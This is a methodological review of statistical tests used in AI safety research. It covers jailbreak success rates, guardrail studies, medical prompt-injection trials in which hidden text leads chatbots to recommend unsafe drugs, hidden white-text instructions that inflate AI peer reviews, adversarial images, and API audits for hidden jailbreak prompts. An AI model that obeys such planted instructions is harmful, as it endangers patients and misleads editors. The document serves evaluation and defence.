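In the appendix, Machado and colleagues repeated the tests with a different judge model, LlamaGuard, which labels each answer safe or unsafe, and used the McNemar test. Removing the safety instruction raised Llama 2's ASR under the Base64 attack from 11% to 26%. Pairing can greatly change the p-value, which is about 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ in an unpaired comparison of those rates but 3 × 10⁻²⁰ in the reported McNemar test. For an exact test to give a value that small, roughly 80 requests must have succeeded only without the safety instruction and a handful only with it.

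### Repeated configurations and a second judge

Llama 2 with all three additions switched on appears in three of the main tables, with ASRs of 22.11%, 23.07% and 24.23% (115, 120 and 126 successes). These were probably separate runs, since Machado and colleagues list random sampling as switched on only for the two Llama models, and the two Zephyr models have identical rates in all three tables. The differences between runs could easily be due to chance (p ≈ 0.42 for the highest against the lowest), but the choice of run affects the comparisons. On success rates alone, the effect of the safety instruction on Llama 2 has a p-value of 0.001 if the baseline is the lowest of the three runs and 0.013 if it is the highest.

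The choice of judge made far more difference. The next table shows the results under the Base64 attack with the safety instruction removed. Vicuna is missing because the paper has no data for it in this configuration.

| Model | Judge with 1–5 scores: ASR, U test | LlamaGuard: ASR, McNemar test |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 22.1% → 31.2%, p = 0.01 | 11% → 26%, p = 3 × 10⁻²⁰ |
| Llama 3 | 1.5% → 6.5%, p = 0.0001 | 0.3% → 0.3%, p = 1 |
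| Zephyr-DPO | 11.7% → 10.4%, p = 0.95 | 0.9% → 5%, p = 0.0001 |
| Zephyr-SFT | 96.2% → 92.9%, p = 0.005 | 58% → 57%, p = 0.55 |
| Mistral-Anthropic | 8.3% → 16.5%, p = 0.00007 | 3% → 2%, p = 0.82 |
| Mistral-CAI | 84.8% → 84.0%, p = 0.39 | 61% → 57%, p = 0.03 |

The two judges' results differ in significance here for five of the six models, although the paper describes them as similar. The test changed along with the judge, so not every disagreement comes from the judge, but the choice of test can't explain the difference between an ASR of 96% and one of 58%. LlamaGuard also sometimes produced output that was neither "safe" nor "unsafe", which left gaps in the tables.

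In the appendix tables on removing the safety instruction, five models have exactly the same rates and p-values for an attack that adds a string of tokens as for one that applies emotional pressure. The numbers match the paper's other results for emotional pressure but not its other results for the token attack, so someone probably copied them into the wrong table. Elsewhere, the paper marks a p-value of 0.07 as significant and one of 0.01 as not significant.

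Machado and colleagues used an attack called best-of-N, in which they altered each request at random 100 times and kept the most harmful answer. If each unaltered request got only one try, the comparison favours the attack even if the alterations do nothing. A request that draws a harmful answer 1% of the time has a 63% chance of drawing at least one in 100 tries. A fair baseline would keep the most harmful of 100 answers to the unaltered request.

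The second experiment compared models trained by different methods. Zephyr-SFT was trained on example answers, and Zephyr-DPO is the same model after further training on preference data. The two differed significantly in all but one of the comparisons shown. With 520 requests, this is good evidence that the two models behave differently, but weak evidence about the training methods, because the experiment used one model per method and a different team using the same methods might get the opposite ranking. The suggestion that models trained with human feedback vary less is based on two models, both from the Llama family.

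The paper's main argument still holds. An ASR measured with one prompt configuration can be badly misleading, since the format instruction alone moved some models from nearly 0% to over 80%. Correcting for pairing or multiple tests would not change that. The smaller differences depend on the judge, and readers have to get the direction of an effect from the rates, once it is clear whether they are percentages.

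### Pairs of prompts with an exact test

Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, studied guardrails, which are filters that read a request and either block it or pass it on to the model. Their attacks disguised harmful requests with encodings, some of which came from a language model that might encode the same request differently each time. To keep the comparisons paired, they encoded each request once and reused the result in every condition. They ran 100 prompts for each combination of model, attack and defence, and compared the outcomes prompt by prompt with the exact McNemar test.

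The main comparison varied the filter's input. A deployed filter receives the attacker's disguised request, but some evaluations give it the original request in plain words, which no real defender would have. The table gives ASRs for one filter, WildGuard, placed in front of two open models.

| Model and encoding | No filter | Filter reads the disguised request | Filter reads the original |
|---|---|---|---|
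| InternVL3, code | 57% | 48% (not significant) | 1% |
| InternVL3, formal logic | 39% | 25% (significant) | 1% |
| Pixtral, code | 60% | 44% (significant) | 1% |
| Pixtral, formal logic | 51% | 31% (significant) | 1% |

Every reduction in the last column has a p-value below 10⁻¹⁰, correctly calculated with an exact test on properly paired data. But these p-values are for a filter that nobody could deploy against this attack, and the real benefit is between a sixth and a third of the reductions shown.

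The ASR also combines the effects of the filter and the model behind it. When the filter read the disguised requests, it blocked 28 to 30 of every 100, and the models refused another 34 to 44, so the filter produced 41% to 45% of all refusals. When it read the original requests, it produced 99%. When Zhang and colleagues sent undisguised requests as images, the filter blocked none, because it reads only text. A McNemar test on the ASR can show that a defended system is safer than an undefended one, but comparing total refusals would not show whether the filter or the model refused the requests.

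The study also contains ten null tests, comparisons of two runs that should differ only by chance. One defence, ECSO, does nothing unless the input includes an image, so running it on text repeats the undefended run. In each of the ten repeats, between 0 and 28 of the 100 verdicts changed, even though the temperature was zero, but the ASR never moved by more than 7 points. On one model, all 100 answers were identical, yet the judge's verdict still changed on three to seven of them.

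The reported numbers are enough to apply the McNemar test to these repeats. In the noisiest pair, 28 verdicts changed and the ASR moved by 2 points, so 15 changed one way and 13 the other, for a p-value of 0.85. The smallest p-value among the ten is 0.07, from a split of seven to one. The test gave no false positives, though ten comparisons are too few to measure its false positive rate. With 100 prompts and 28 changed verdicts, the split has to be at least 20 to 8 to reach 0.05, so the ASR has to move by at least 12 points.

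A p-value from one day's data doesn't account for variation between days. Zhang and colleagues tested 18 conditions on more than one day and found that the attack success rate differed by up to 10 points, with a median of 2. They then repeated the full comparison between the two kinds of filter access. Most gaps changed little (the median change was 3 points), but the gap for ECSO shrank from 23 points to 10, though its direction stayed the same.

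They also had three more judge models rescore stored answers. The absolute ASRs differed by a factor of two to four, because the judges disagreed about answers that reproduced an attack's outline without its harmful content. But all four judges agreed on the direction and significance of the paired contrasts, unlike the two judges in the IBM experiments. Most of those contrasts were large, which surely made agreement more likely.

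### 216 medical dialogues from 12 scenarios

Lee, Jun and colleagues (2025), in *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*, tested whether hidden instructions could make chatbots recommend unsafe treatments. They simulated an attacker who intercepted a patient's message and added text before it reached the chatbot. Some additions made an unsafe treatment sound suitable for the patient, and others presented fabricated medical evidence. An attack counted as successful if the chatbot recommended the unsafe treatment at the fourth turn of the conversation.

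The chatbots gave an unsafe recommendation in 102 of 108 dialogues with the attack and 4 of 108 without it. Lee and colleagues compared the two with the McNemar test and found significant differences for all three models. GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite gave in every time, and Claude 3 Haiku gave in 30 times out of 36. (The methods section also names the Wilcoxon signed-rank test for continuous measurements, but the p-values in the results all concern yes/no outcomes.)

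The 108 dialogues in each condition come from 12 clinical scenarios, each run three times on each of three models, so they are not 108 different cases. Matching runs by number also doesn't create real pairs, because the first attacked run of a scenario is no more closely related to the first control run than to the second.

The main finding holds under the strictest treatment of this problem, which is to average over models and runs. That leaves 12 scenarios, each with nine attacked and nine control dialogues. Based on the reported failures, the attack succeeded in at least six of the nine dialogues in every scenario. The entire control condition had only four unsafe recommendations, so the attacked rate was higher in all 12 scenarios. A two-sided sign test gives p = 2/2¹², or about 0.0005. This is far larger than the p-value from treating the 108 pairs as independent, but it is still strong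 evidence, and it supports a claim about similar scenarios on these three models.

Some of the subgroup results are not significant when each scenario, rather than each dialogue, counts as one observation. Lee and colleagues also checked whether the unsafe advice persisted at the sixth turn. For opioids, it did in 18 of 36 attacked dialogues and 10 of 36 controls (p = 0.02). An exact McNemar test gives that p-value if nine pairs changed in one direction and one in the other. But the 36 pairs come from four scenarios, and a sign test on four scenarios can't give a p-value below 0.125, even if all four change in the same direction.

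In the category for drugs that are toxic to the nervous system, the unsafe advice persisted in five of nine attacked dialogues and none of the nine controls. The paper gives a p-value of 0.06 for this difference in one place and 0.03 in another. With five changes in one direction and none in the other, the two-sided value is 2/32, or 0.0625, and the one-sided value is half that. The methods specify two-sided tests, so 0.06 is right. Neither value supports a claim about dangerous drug interactions in general, because the category has only one scenario, with the same patient taking the same two drugs.

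The paper's groupings are also inconsistent, which makes its subgroups harder to check. It lists five scenarios in the extremely high harm category, which should produce 45 attacked dialogues, but it reports only 36. For the control condition, it reports four unsafe recommendations overall but only one in the breakdown by category.

In October 2025 Lee and colleagues tried a refined attack on three flagship models of the time, using the scenario in which a pregnant patient is recommended thalidomide, a drug that causes severe birth defects. The attack succeeded in five of five runs on GPT-5 and on Gemini 2.5 Pro, and in four of five on Claude 4.5 Sonnet, with no unsafe recommendations in the controls. They reported these counts without a test because there were so few runs. Fisher's exact test, which compares two unpaired proportions, would have given p-values of 0.008 for five against none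 and 0.048 for four against none. These p-values weren't needed, because they would have applied only to repeated runs of one conversation and the counts already show that the attack can work on these models.

### Thirty runs on one paper

Choi, Jun and colleagues (2026) extended the use of repeated runs in *Invisible Text Injection and Peer Review by AI Models*, which shares several authors with the medical trial. The team asked chatbots to review four versions of one urology paper, one without planted errors and three with errors in the methods, the results or the discussion. Some copies contained a hidden message, in white text on a white background, that urged a favourable review. The team ran each condition 30 times on each of three models.

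They used Welch's t-test to compare average review scores, on a scale from 1 to 5, and Fisher's exact test to compare acceptance rates. These are the scores for an ordinary review request, with standard deviations in brackets.

| Model | Without hidden text | With hidden text |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 4.00 (0.00) | 4.99 (0.09) |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2.50 (0.50) | 5.00 (0.00) |
| GPT-4o mini | 3.14 (0.24) | 4.85 (0.36) |

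All three p-values are below 0.001, and recommendations to accept the paper rose from 0% to nearly 100%. When the models were asked to be strict, Claude and Gemini still recommended acceptance every time. GPT-4o mini almost never did, but it recommended minor revision for every manuscript and still gave significantly higher scores.

With effects this large, the choice between Welch's test and a rank test hardly matters. The bigger issue is that the 30 runs, like repeated answers to one prompt, can't show how much the effect of hidden text varies between papers. Claude also gave the unaltered manuscripts a score of 4 every time, so each run after the first few added almost no information.

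Miller's variance formula, adapted to a difference between two conditions, shows how much this matters. With $n$ papers, $K$ runs per condition on each, a standard deviation of $\sigma$ between runs on one paper and of $\tau$ between the papers' true effects, the standard error of the average effect is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\tau^2 + 2\sigma^2/K}{n}}$$

If $\tau$ and $\sigma$ are both half a point, 30 runs on one paper give a standard error of 0.52, but a test that looks only at the variation between runs would use 0.13. With 3,000 runs, the test would use 0.013, although the true standard error would still be 0.50. Spreading the original 30 runs over ten papers, three runs each, would reduce the true standard error to 0.20. It is impossible to estimate $\tau$ from only one paper, so the p-value can't include it.

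The four versions share nearly all their text, so they don't count as four papers. They can help test whether hidden text makes the models miss errors, but each kind of error appears in only one manuscript. With the hidden text, the share of reviews that found all the planted errors fell from 18.9% to 8.5% overall (p < 0.001). Almost all of that fall comes from the version with errors in its methods, where the share dropped from 56.3% to 25.6%. In the other two flawed versions, it was below 0.5% with or without the hidden text, so the overall p-value depends on only one of the three kinds of error.

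Choi and colleagues acknowledge that using manuscripts from one specialty and one team limits how far their findings generalise. The experiment shows that a hidden sentence can completely change these three models' recommendations, which even a single paper would be enough to establish. Estimating how often this would work on the papers that journals receive would require a sample of those papers.

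Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, found an effect that shrank on new material. They tested attacks on medical advice with about 200 distinct patient notes, compared with 12 distinct cases in the medical dialogue trial. A malicious addition to the prompt reduced the share of patients for whom GPT-4 recommended a COVID-19 vaccine from 100% to 4%. The same attack had only limited success with patient summaries taken from published articles, which more runs on the hospital notes would not have revealed. Yang and colleagues attribute the limited success to the attack's wording, which they had written with hospital patients in mind.

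They reported a 95% confidence interval for each rate, calculated by resampling, but no hypothesis tests. GPT-4o recommended the vaccine for 88% of patients before the attack (83% to 92%) and 6% after it (3% to 10%). These intervals are so far apart that a p-value is unnecessary.

Separate intervals are less useful when the change is small. GPT-4 recommended a CT scan for 49% of patients (42% to 56%) before further training on harmless data and for 58% (51% to 65%) afterward. The intervals overlap, but both rates come from the same patients' notes. The percentages are consistent with 98 and 117 of 201 patients. An exact McNemar test on those counts could give a p-value anywhere from 0.000004 to 0.19, depending on how many individual recommendations changed. An interval for the paired difference would therefore have been more informative than two separate ones.

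## Tests of whole output distributions and of changed models

A rank test uses one score per output, so it can detect only changes that affect the score. If a suffix makes a chatbot recommend a different but equally safe drug, every harmfulness score may stay the same. Other tests compare the outputs more fully, usually by measuring how similar they are to one another. Some can also show whether the model itself has changed.

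### Distribution-based perturbation analysis

Rauba and colleagues call their method distribution-based perturbation analysis. It tests one prompt at a time, in four steps:

1. Sample $k$ answers to the original prompt and $k$ to the perturbed one.
2. Turn each answer into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that a separate model computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Calculate the cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle between two embeddings) for every pair of original answers, and for every pairing of an original answer with a perturbed one. Call these two sets of similarities $P_0$ and $P_1$.
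3. Measure the gap between $P_0$ and $P_1$.
4. Shuffle the $2k$ answers into two new groups of $k$, repeat steps 2 and 3, and do this $B$ times. If $c$ of the shuffles give a gap at least as large as the real one, the p-value is $(1+c)/(1+B)$.

$P_0$ shows how much the answers vary anyway, and $P_1$ shows how much the perturbed answers differ from the original ones. For the gap, Rauba and colleagues use the Jensen-Shannon divergence,

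$$\omega = \tfrac12 D(P_0 \,\|\, M) + \tfrac12 D(P_1 \,\|\, M)$$

where $M$ is the average of the two distributions and $D$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution departs from another. The value of $\omega$ is zero only if the two sets of similarities have the same distribution.

The shuffle has to move whole answers rather than individual similarities. Ten answers per condition produce 45 similarities in $P_0$ and 100 in $P_1$, but all 145 come from only 20 answers. One odd original answer lowers nine similarities in the first set and ten in the second. Shuffling the similarities would treat them as independent observations, which is the same mistake as counting 50 answers to one prompt as 50 prompts.

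Suppose each answer recommends either drugs or surgery, and two answers have a similarity of 1 if they agree and 0 if they don't. Nine of the ten original answers and five of the ten perturbed answers recommend drugs. 36 of the 45 original pairs agree (80%), compared with 50 of the 100 mixed pairs (50%). Shuffling the similarities gives a p-value of about 0.001. Shuffling the answers gives 0.07, because 7% of all possible splits put nine or ten of the 14 drug answers in the "original" group. The error gets worse with more answers. If the model recommends drugs 70% of the time in both conditions, then with 100 answers per condition, shuffling the similarities would produce a false positive about half the time.

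The 2024 version of the method, in Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar's *Quantifying perturbation impacts for large language models*, wrongly assumed that the similarities themselves were exchangeable, although an appendix described pooling the answers. The 2025 version shuffles the answers and explains that the similarities are correlated.

### What the similarities can miss

The test never compares perturbed answers with each other, so the result can depend on which condition counts as the original. In the example, exchanging the two conditions raises the p-value from 0.07 to 0.63. If the original answers recommend drugs with probability $p$ and the perturbed ones with probability $q$, the expected share of agreeing pairs is higher in $P_0$ than in $P_1$ by

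$$(p-q)(2p-1)$$

This is zero whenever $p$ is one half. So if a chatbot that complies with half of its requests started complying with all of them, the two sets of similarities would still have the same distribution. With real embeddings, refusals usually resemble one another more closely than compliant answers do, which would help the test detect the change. A tester can also guard against this problem by running the test in both directions and correcting for the two tests.

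The embedding can also misjudge similarity. It might place "take 5 mg" and "take 50 mg" close together, or place two paraphrases of the same advice far apart. Rauba and colleagues accept this limitation because they want to detect changes in meaning. They interpret a non-significant result as "no detectable semantic shift" under the chosen similarity, so the model's distribution of texts may still have changed.

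### Case studies on nine models

In the first case study, Rauba and colleagues put an instruction such as "Act as a doctor" before a healthcare question. They expected four medical roles not to change the answers and four other roles (a comedian, a robot from the future, a conference reviewer and a child) to change them. The counts below come from their results table and use a 0.05 significance level.

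| Models | Significant shifts, medical roles | Significant shifts, other roles |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 | 0 of 8 | 5 of 8 |
| Seven smaller models | 7 of 28 | 6 of 28 |

Rauba and colleagues conclude that smaller models are less robust, but their counts support only the narrower claim that the smaller models' answers didn't shift in the expected pattern. Two of the smaller models, Phi-3-mini and MagicPrompt, showed no significant shift for any role. They may have ignored the instruction, or their answers may already have varied too much for the test to detect the instruction's effect. The researchers don't report how many answers they sampled or how many times they shuffled them, so the power of these tests is unknown.

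Comparing the gap $\omega$ with zero exaggerates the effect size, because two finite sets of similarities never match exactly. Even when the result was not significant, $\omega$ ranged from 0.12 to 0.28, and the significant values began at 0.24. The average of $\omega$ over the shuffles is a better baseline than zero.

Whether a role had a significant effect on GPT-3.5's answers depended on the embedding and on the measure used to compare outputs. With OpenAI's Ada embedding, the default, none of the four medical roles had a significant effect, but with each of three other embeddings, all eight roles did. The doctor role had no significant effect under the Jensen-Shannon divergence, but three versions of the energy distance gave p < 0.001. The ranking of roles was steadier, with "child" and "comedian" at or near the top under most of the choices. These results don't settle whether acting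 as a doctor changes GPT-3.5's answers, but acting as a child clearly changes them more.

The effect of prompt length was less regular. Rauba and colleagues varied the length from 100 to 900 tokens and found no significant shifts at 800 or 900. At 600 tokens, three of the four medical roles had significant effects, but the comedian role did not.

The second case study measured error rates on prompts about heart disease. Some perturbations, such as changing the patient's name, should not affect the advice, while others should, such as changing the cholesterol level enough to alter the patient's risk group. Rauba and colleagues call the share of significant results in the first group the false positive rate and the share in the second group the true positive rate. Of the models they tried, Phi-3 had the highest true positive rate when they allowed 1% false positives, and Mistral 7B had the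 highest when they allowed 5%.

These error rates measure how often the model fails to behave as it should. If a chatbot really gives different advice to patients with different names, the statistical test is right to reject its null hypothesis, but the result still counts as a false positive because the advice shouldn't depend on the name. Measuring the test's own false positive rate would require comparing two batches of answers to the same prompt.

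The same caution applies to paraphrases. In the 2024 version, rewording a question without changing its meaning produced a significant shift 5% of the time for GPT-3.5, 15% for GPT-4 and 45% for MagicPrompt. Rauba and colleagues treat these rates as a measure of robustness. But the standard deviation for GPT-4 was 30 percentage points, so the gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 is weak evidence that GPT-3.5 is more robust.

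The third case study kept the prompt fixed and compared other models with GPT-4. In the 2024 version, the average p-value was 0.02 for Llama 3.1 8B, 0.10 for GPT-2 and 0.37 for MagicPrompt. GPT-2 dates from 2019 and MagicPrompt writes prompts for an image generator, so their medical advice would clearly differ from GPT-4's. The non-significant results for these two models almost certainly reflect the test's lack of power. They are not evidence that the models are "aligned" with GPT-4 in the sense that Rauba and colleagues suggest.

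### Maximum mean discrepancy

An older statistic, the *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD), adds the comparison that distribution-based perturbation analysis leaves out. It starts from a *kernel* $k$, a function that gives the similarity of two items. For samples $x$ and $y$, the squared MMD is

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \overline{k(x,x')} + \overline{k(y,y')} - 2\,\overline{k(x,y)}$$

where the bars denote averages over pairs of different items. If items resemble others in their own sample more than items in the other sample, the result is positive. In the example with drugs and surgery, the expected value is $2(p-q)^2$, which is zero only when the two rates are equal. Shuffling the 20 answers gives a p-value of 0.14 whichever condition comes first.

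The name "maximum mean discrepancy" comes from an equivalent definition. The MMD is the largest difference between a function's averages over the two distributions, among all functions in a class determined by the kernel. With a suitable kernel, the MMD is zero only if the two distributions are identical, so in principle a test based on it can detect any change. In 2017 two research teams applied such tests to adversarial images, which are pictures altered slightly so that a classifier mislabels them, and got opposite results.

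### The dispute over adversarial images

Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues (2017), in *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples*, argued that adversarial inputs must follow a different distribution from the training data, since otherwise the classifier would label them correctly. Their test used a Gaussian kernel, which rates two images as less similar the more their pixel values differ. They ran the test 200 times at each sample size and counted an attack as detected only if all 200 runs rejected the null hypothesis at the 0.05 level. On unaltered images, the test accepted the null hypothesis about 95% of the time, as it should.

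The table shows their results on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with 784 pixels each. The MMD between unaltered training and test images was 0.105.

| Attack | Typical change | MMD | Images needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| On a support vector machine | Whole image | 0.52 | 10 |
| Fast gradient sign | Whole image | 0.60 | 50 |
| Saliency map | About 20 pixels | 0.14 | 100 |
| On a decision tree | About 1 pixel | 0.10 | Not detected with 500 |

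Samples of 50 were also enough to detect most attacks on Android malware and cancer data. All these attacks caused misclassification, but how well the test detected them depended on how much they altered the input. Harmless alterations could produce larger MMD values than any attack in the table. Blurring the digits gave 1.02, and mirroring them gave 0.31, more than twice the saliency map attack's value. A rejection therefore showed that the images were unusual, but not that anyone had attacked them.

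Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tried the same test on a stronger attack, which uses optimisation to find the smallest change that makes the classifier choose a wrong label. On MNIST, the average distance between an original digit and its altered version was 2.05. The fast gradient sign attack in the table shifts every pixel by 0.275, which produces a distance of up to 7.7.

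With 100 of these images, the test gave a p-value above 0.05. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, it still missed the attack with all 10,000 test images. The attack was not designed to evade the test. Carlini and Wagner argued that because MMD was among the most powerful tests for high-dimensional data, statistical tests would need significant modification to detect adversarial examples. Grosse and colleagues conceded in a footnote that their approach was vulnerable to optimisation-based attacks.

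The experimental design may partly explain this failure. If the 10,000 natural photographs were the originals of the attacked images, every altered image had a nearly identical counterpart in the other sample. Shuffling the images ignores this pairing, which reduces the test's power, as with any unpaired test of paired data.

Gao, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Maximum Mean Discrepancy Test is Aware of Adversarial Attacks*, repeated the experiment on CIFAR-10 with six attacks and confirmed that the test with a Gaussian kernel failed. They disagreed about the cause and named three problems:

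- A Gaussian kernel compares images pixel by pixel, which is a poor measure of how similar two photographs are.
- Earlier researchers had not chosen the kernel's settings to maximise power. In particular, the bandwidth determines how quickly similarity falls with distance, and a bad choice can greatly reduce power.
- Adversarial images may depend on each other, which makes the ordinary test's false positive rate too high.

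To solve the first two problems, Gao and colleagues built a kernel on the features that a trained classifier computes in its later layers, and tuned it to maximise the estimated power. For the third, they generated four altered versions of each photograph, which is like sampling several answers to one prompt. The ordinary test's false positive rate then rose above 5%. They replaced the shuffle with a *wild bootstrap*, which multiplies the terms of the statistic by random numbers correlated with their neighbours, so the simulated results preserve the dependence in the data. This brought the false positive rate back to normal. Gao and colleagues concluded that natural and adversarial images come from different distributions and that an MMD test can detect this.

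Their features come from a classifier, and the attacks change what a classifier computes, so a difference in the features is unsurprising. But using features doesn't guarantee detection. Carlini and Wagner also tested a detector that measured how typical an image's features were for its assigned class. On CIFAR-10, 80% of the adversarial images looked *more* typical than the originals. On MNIST, the detector worked until they added a term to the attack that penalised detection. The altered digits then evaded it, but the average distance rose from 2.05 to 3.81.

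All three teams compared inputs or internal features, but a tester who wants to know whether an attack changed a model's *answers* would compare outputs. The outputs in these experiments had changed, because attackers build adversarial images to get a wrong label. The p-value above 0.05 for 10,000 photographs therefore did not mean that the attack had changed nothing. A result of "no difference" depends on the test's kernel, sample size and assumptions about dependence. A different kernel can reverse the result on the same images, as a different embedding did for GPT-3.5's answers.

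### Checking which model an API serves

So far the model has stayed fixed while the prompt or image changed, except in the comparisons with GPT-4. Changes to the model also matter, because many people use models through an API, an internet service that takes their requests and shows them only the answers. The provider could save money by serving a *quantized* model, whose weights it stores at lower precision, or could add a hidden instruction to every request.

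Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, designed a test for models whose weights are public, so the auditor can run an authentic copy. She sends each of $n$ prompts to the API once and to her copy $m$ times. She then scores every answer by how surprising its tokens are to the authentic model, which ranks all possible tokens by probability at each step. The score is the average logarithm of the ranks of the answer's tokens. Zhu and colleagues chose this score because it separated models better than four alternatives.

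Let $s_i$ be the API's score on prompt $i$, and $s_{i1}, \dots, s_{im}$ the scores of the authentic answers. The auditor computes

$$r_i = \frac{1}{m}\left(\#\{j: s_{ij} < s_i\} + V_i\,\#\{j: s_{ij} = s_i\}\right)$$

where $V_i$ is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties. If the API serves the authentic model, its answer is equally likely to fall anywhere among the authentic ones, so the values of $r_i$ are spread evenly between 0 and 1, apart from a small error because $m$ is finite. The Cramér-von Mises statistic measures departures from an even spread. With the values in increasing order, $r_{(1)}$ to $r_{(n)}$, it is

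$$C = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(r_{(i)} - \frac{i-\tfrac12}{n}\right)^2 + \frac{1}{12n}$$

A large $C$ gives a small p-value.

This is close to running a Mann-Whitney U test separately on each prompt. Apart from tie-breaking, $r_i$ is the U statistic for one API answer against $m$ authentic ones, divided by the number of pairs. Testing whether the $r_i$ average one half would detect only a tendency for API answers to score higher or lower. The Cramér-von Mises test also responds if the $r_i$ cluster in the middle or at both ends, as they might if the provider used a different temperature. Each prompt contributes one $r_i$, however many authentic answers are used to compute it.

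Zhu and colleagues used 100 prompts from real conversations, with $m = 100$. They compared their test with an MMD test and a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, giving each test 100 API calls. The MMD test used ten prompts with ten answers each. To imitate a provider who hides the substitution, they sent only a fraction of the requests to the changed model and measured power as that fraction rose from 0 to 1. The table gives the average power over all fractions. A test that rejected 5% of the time regardless of the model would score 0.05.

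| Change to the model | Rank-based uniformity | MMD | Kolmogorov-Smirnov |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, 4-bit weights | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.47 |
| Mistral 7B, 4-bit weights | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Gemma 2 9B, 4-bit weights | 0.39 | 0.21 | 0.02 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, 8-bit weights | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.01 |
| Mistral 7B, 8-bit weights | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Gemma 2 9B, 8-bit weights | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
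| Hidden jailbreak prompt (six cases) | 0.86–0.90 | 0.75–0.82 | 0.85–0.87 |

Hidden jailbreak prompts were easy to detect, with an average power of 0.89. A test would have that average if it always rejected once about 12% of requests went to the changed model. Quantization to 4 bits was harder to detect, and for the 8-bit versions of Mistral and Gemma, the uniformity test did no better than a test that ignores the data. Passing this audit is therefore good evidence that a model has no hidden jailbreak prompt of the kinds tested, but it doesn't help rule out 8-bit weights.

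The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test used the same scores but pooled them across prompts, so differences between prompts hid some of the differences between models. On programming and mathematics prompts, the uniformity test had the highest power in six of the eight comparisons in which any test worked, according to the printed figures (the text gives seven). It also detected further training on 500 examples within the first pass through them.

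### An audit of live services

Zhu and colleagues then audited three models on commercial services, using a local copy of each on one type of graphics processor as the reference. For comparison, they also ran the models locally on a second type. The table shows how often each test rejected the null hypothesis in 500 trials.

| Model and where it ran | Rank-based uniformity | MMD | Kolmogorov-Smirnov |
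|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, Novita | 99% | 100% | 53% |
| Llama, Nebius | 96% | 94% | 43% |
| Gemma, Nebius | 31% | 43% | 1% |
| Mistral, Hugging Face | 19% | 100% | 0% |
| Llama, local | 9% | 14% | 0% |
| Mistral, local | 6% | 14% | 0% |
| Gemma, local | 6% | 8% | 0% |

Both Llama services clearly differed from the reference, but the tests can't show why. The provider may have used quantized weights, different software or different sampling settings, none of which is necessarily deceptive.

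Zhu and colleagues treated any rejection rate below 50% as no significant difference, which is lenient for the Gemma service. A test that rejects 31% of the time on that service and 6% of the time on a local copy has probably found a real difference, though one too small for 100 prompts to detect reliably. Even in the local runs, the MMD test rejected 14% of the time for two of the three models. Different processors can shift token probabilities slightly, so the test may have detected a tiny real change, or its false positive rate may be too high. A second batch from the *same* processor would help distinguish these explanations.

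The Mistral result occurred because the service left out a space at the start of each answer. The MMD test compared answers character by character, so the missing space shifted every later character and made otherwise identical sentences look different. After the researchers restored the space, the rejection rate fell from 100% to 21%. The test had correctly detected a difference in the outputs, but one that no user would care about. The missing space had almost no effect on the uniformity test.

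The uniformity test needs the authentic weights, so nobody outside the company could use it on a proprietary chatbot. Zhu and colleagues also did not try it against a provider who knows the method and sends prompts that look like an audit to the authentic model. But the test uses ordinary prompts, each sent only once, so an audit is harder to recognise than one that repeats the same ten prompts.

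### Testing as betting

An auditor who wants to catch changes as they happen has to keep testing. If she computes an ordinary p-value after every batch of prompts, each test adds another chance of a false positive. *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) adapts a method that lets her test as often as she likes and stop at any time without this problem.

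The method measures evidence by the winnings from a series of bets. The auditor starts with an imaginary wealth of 1 and bets that the new model behaves differently from the old one. If the null hypothesis is true, the bets are fair, so she can't gain on average. She rejects the null hypothesis if her wealth ever reaches $1/\alpha$, which is 20 for a significance level $\alpha$ of 0.05. By *Ville's inequality*, this happens at most 5% of the time when the null hypothesis is true. To see why, suppose she stops betting as soon as she has 20. If she got there more than 5% of the time, her average wealth would exceed 1, which is impossible with fair bets.

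For each prompt, a scoring function rates the old model's answer $b$ and the new model's answer $b'$ between 0 and 1, for instance for toxicity. A small neural network $\phi$ turns each score into a stake. The auditor then multiplies her wealth by

$$S = 1 + \phi(b) - \phi(b')$$

The network learns from earlier batches to give positive stakes to scores that are more common under the old model and negative stakes to scores more common under the new one. It bets on each batch before training on it, since a bettor who already knew the result could always win.

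Suppose that scores are only "harmless" or "toxic", and that the network has settled on stakes of +0.2 and −0.2. If only the new model's answer is toxic, wealth rises by 40%. If only the old model's is, wealth falls by 40%, and if the two agree, it stays the same. As in the McNemar test, only changed outcomes count. If the first kind of change happens on 15% of prompts and the second on 5%, the logarithm of her wealth grows by

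$$0.15 \ln 1.4 + 0.05 \ln 0.6 \approx 0.025$$

per prompt. She needs $\ln 20 \approx 3.0$, so she would reject after roughly 120 prompts. In practice it takes longer, because the network has to learn its stakes first. If both kinds of change happen equally often, her wealth tends to shrink.

### A tolerance for small changes

Companies often update their models, and an auditor may not want an alarm for every trivial difference, so Richter and colleagues added a tolerance $\epsilon$. The null hypothesis is now that the distance between the two score distributions is at most $\epsilon$. This distance is the largest average value of $\phi(b) - \phi(b')$ over all allowed networks. The auditor divides each $S$ by $e^{\epsilon}$. If the distance is within the tolerance, the average of $S$ is at most $1 + \epsilon$, which is never more than $e^{\epsilon}$, so she still can't gain on average and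 the guarantee holds.

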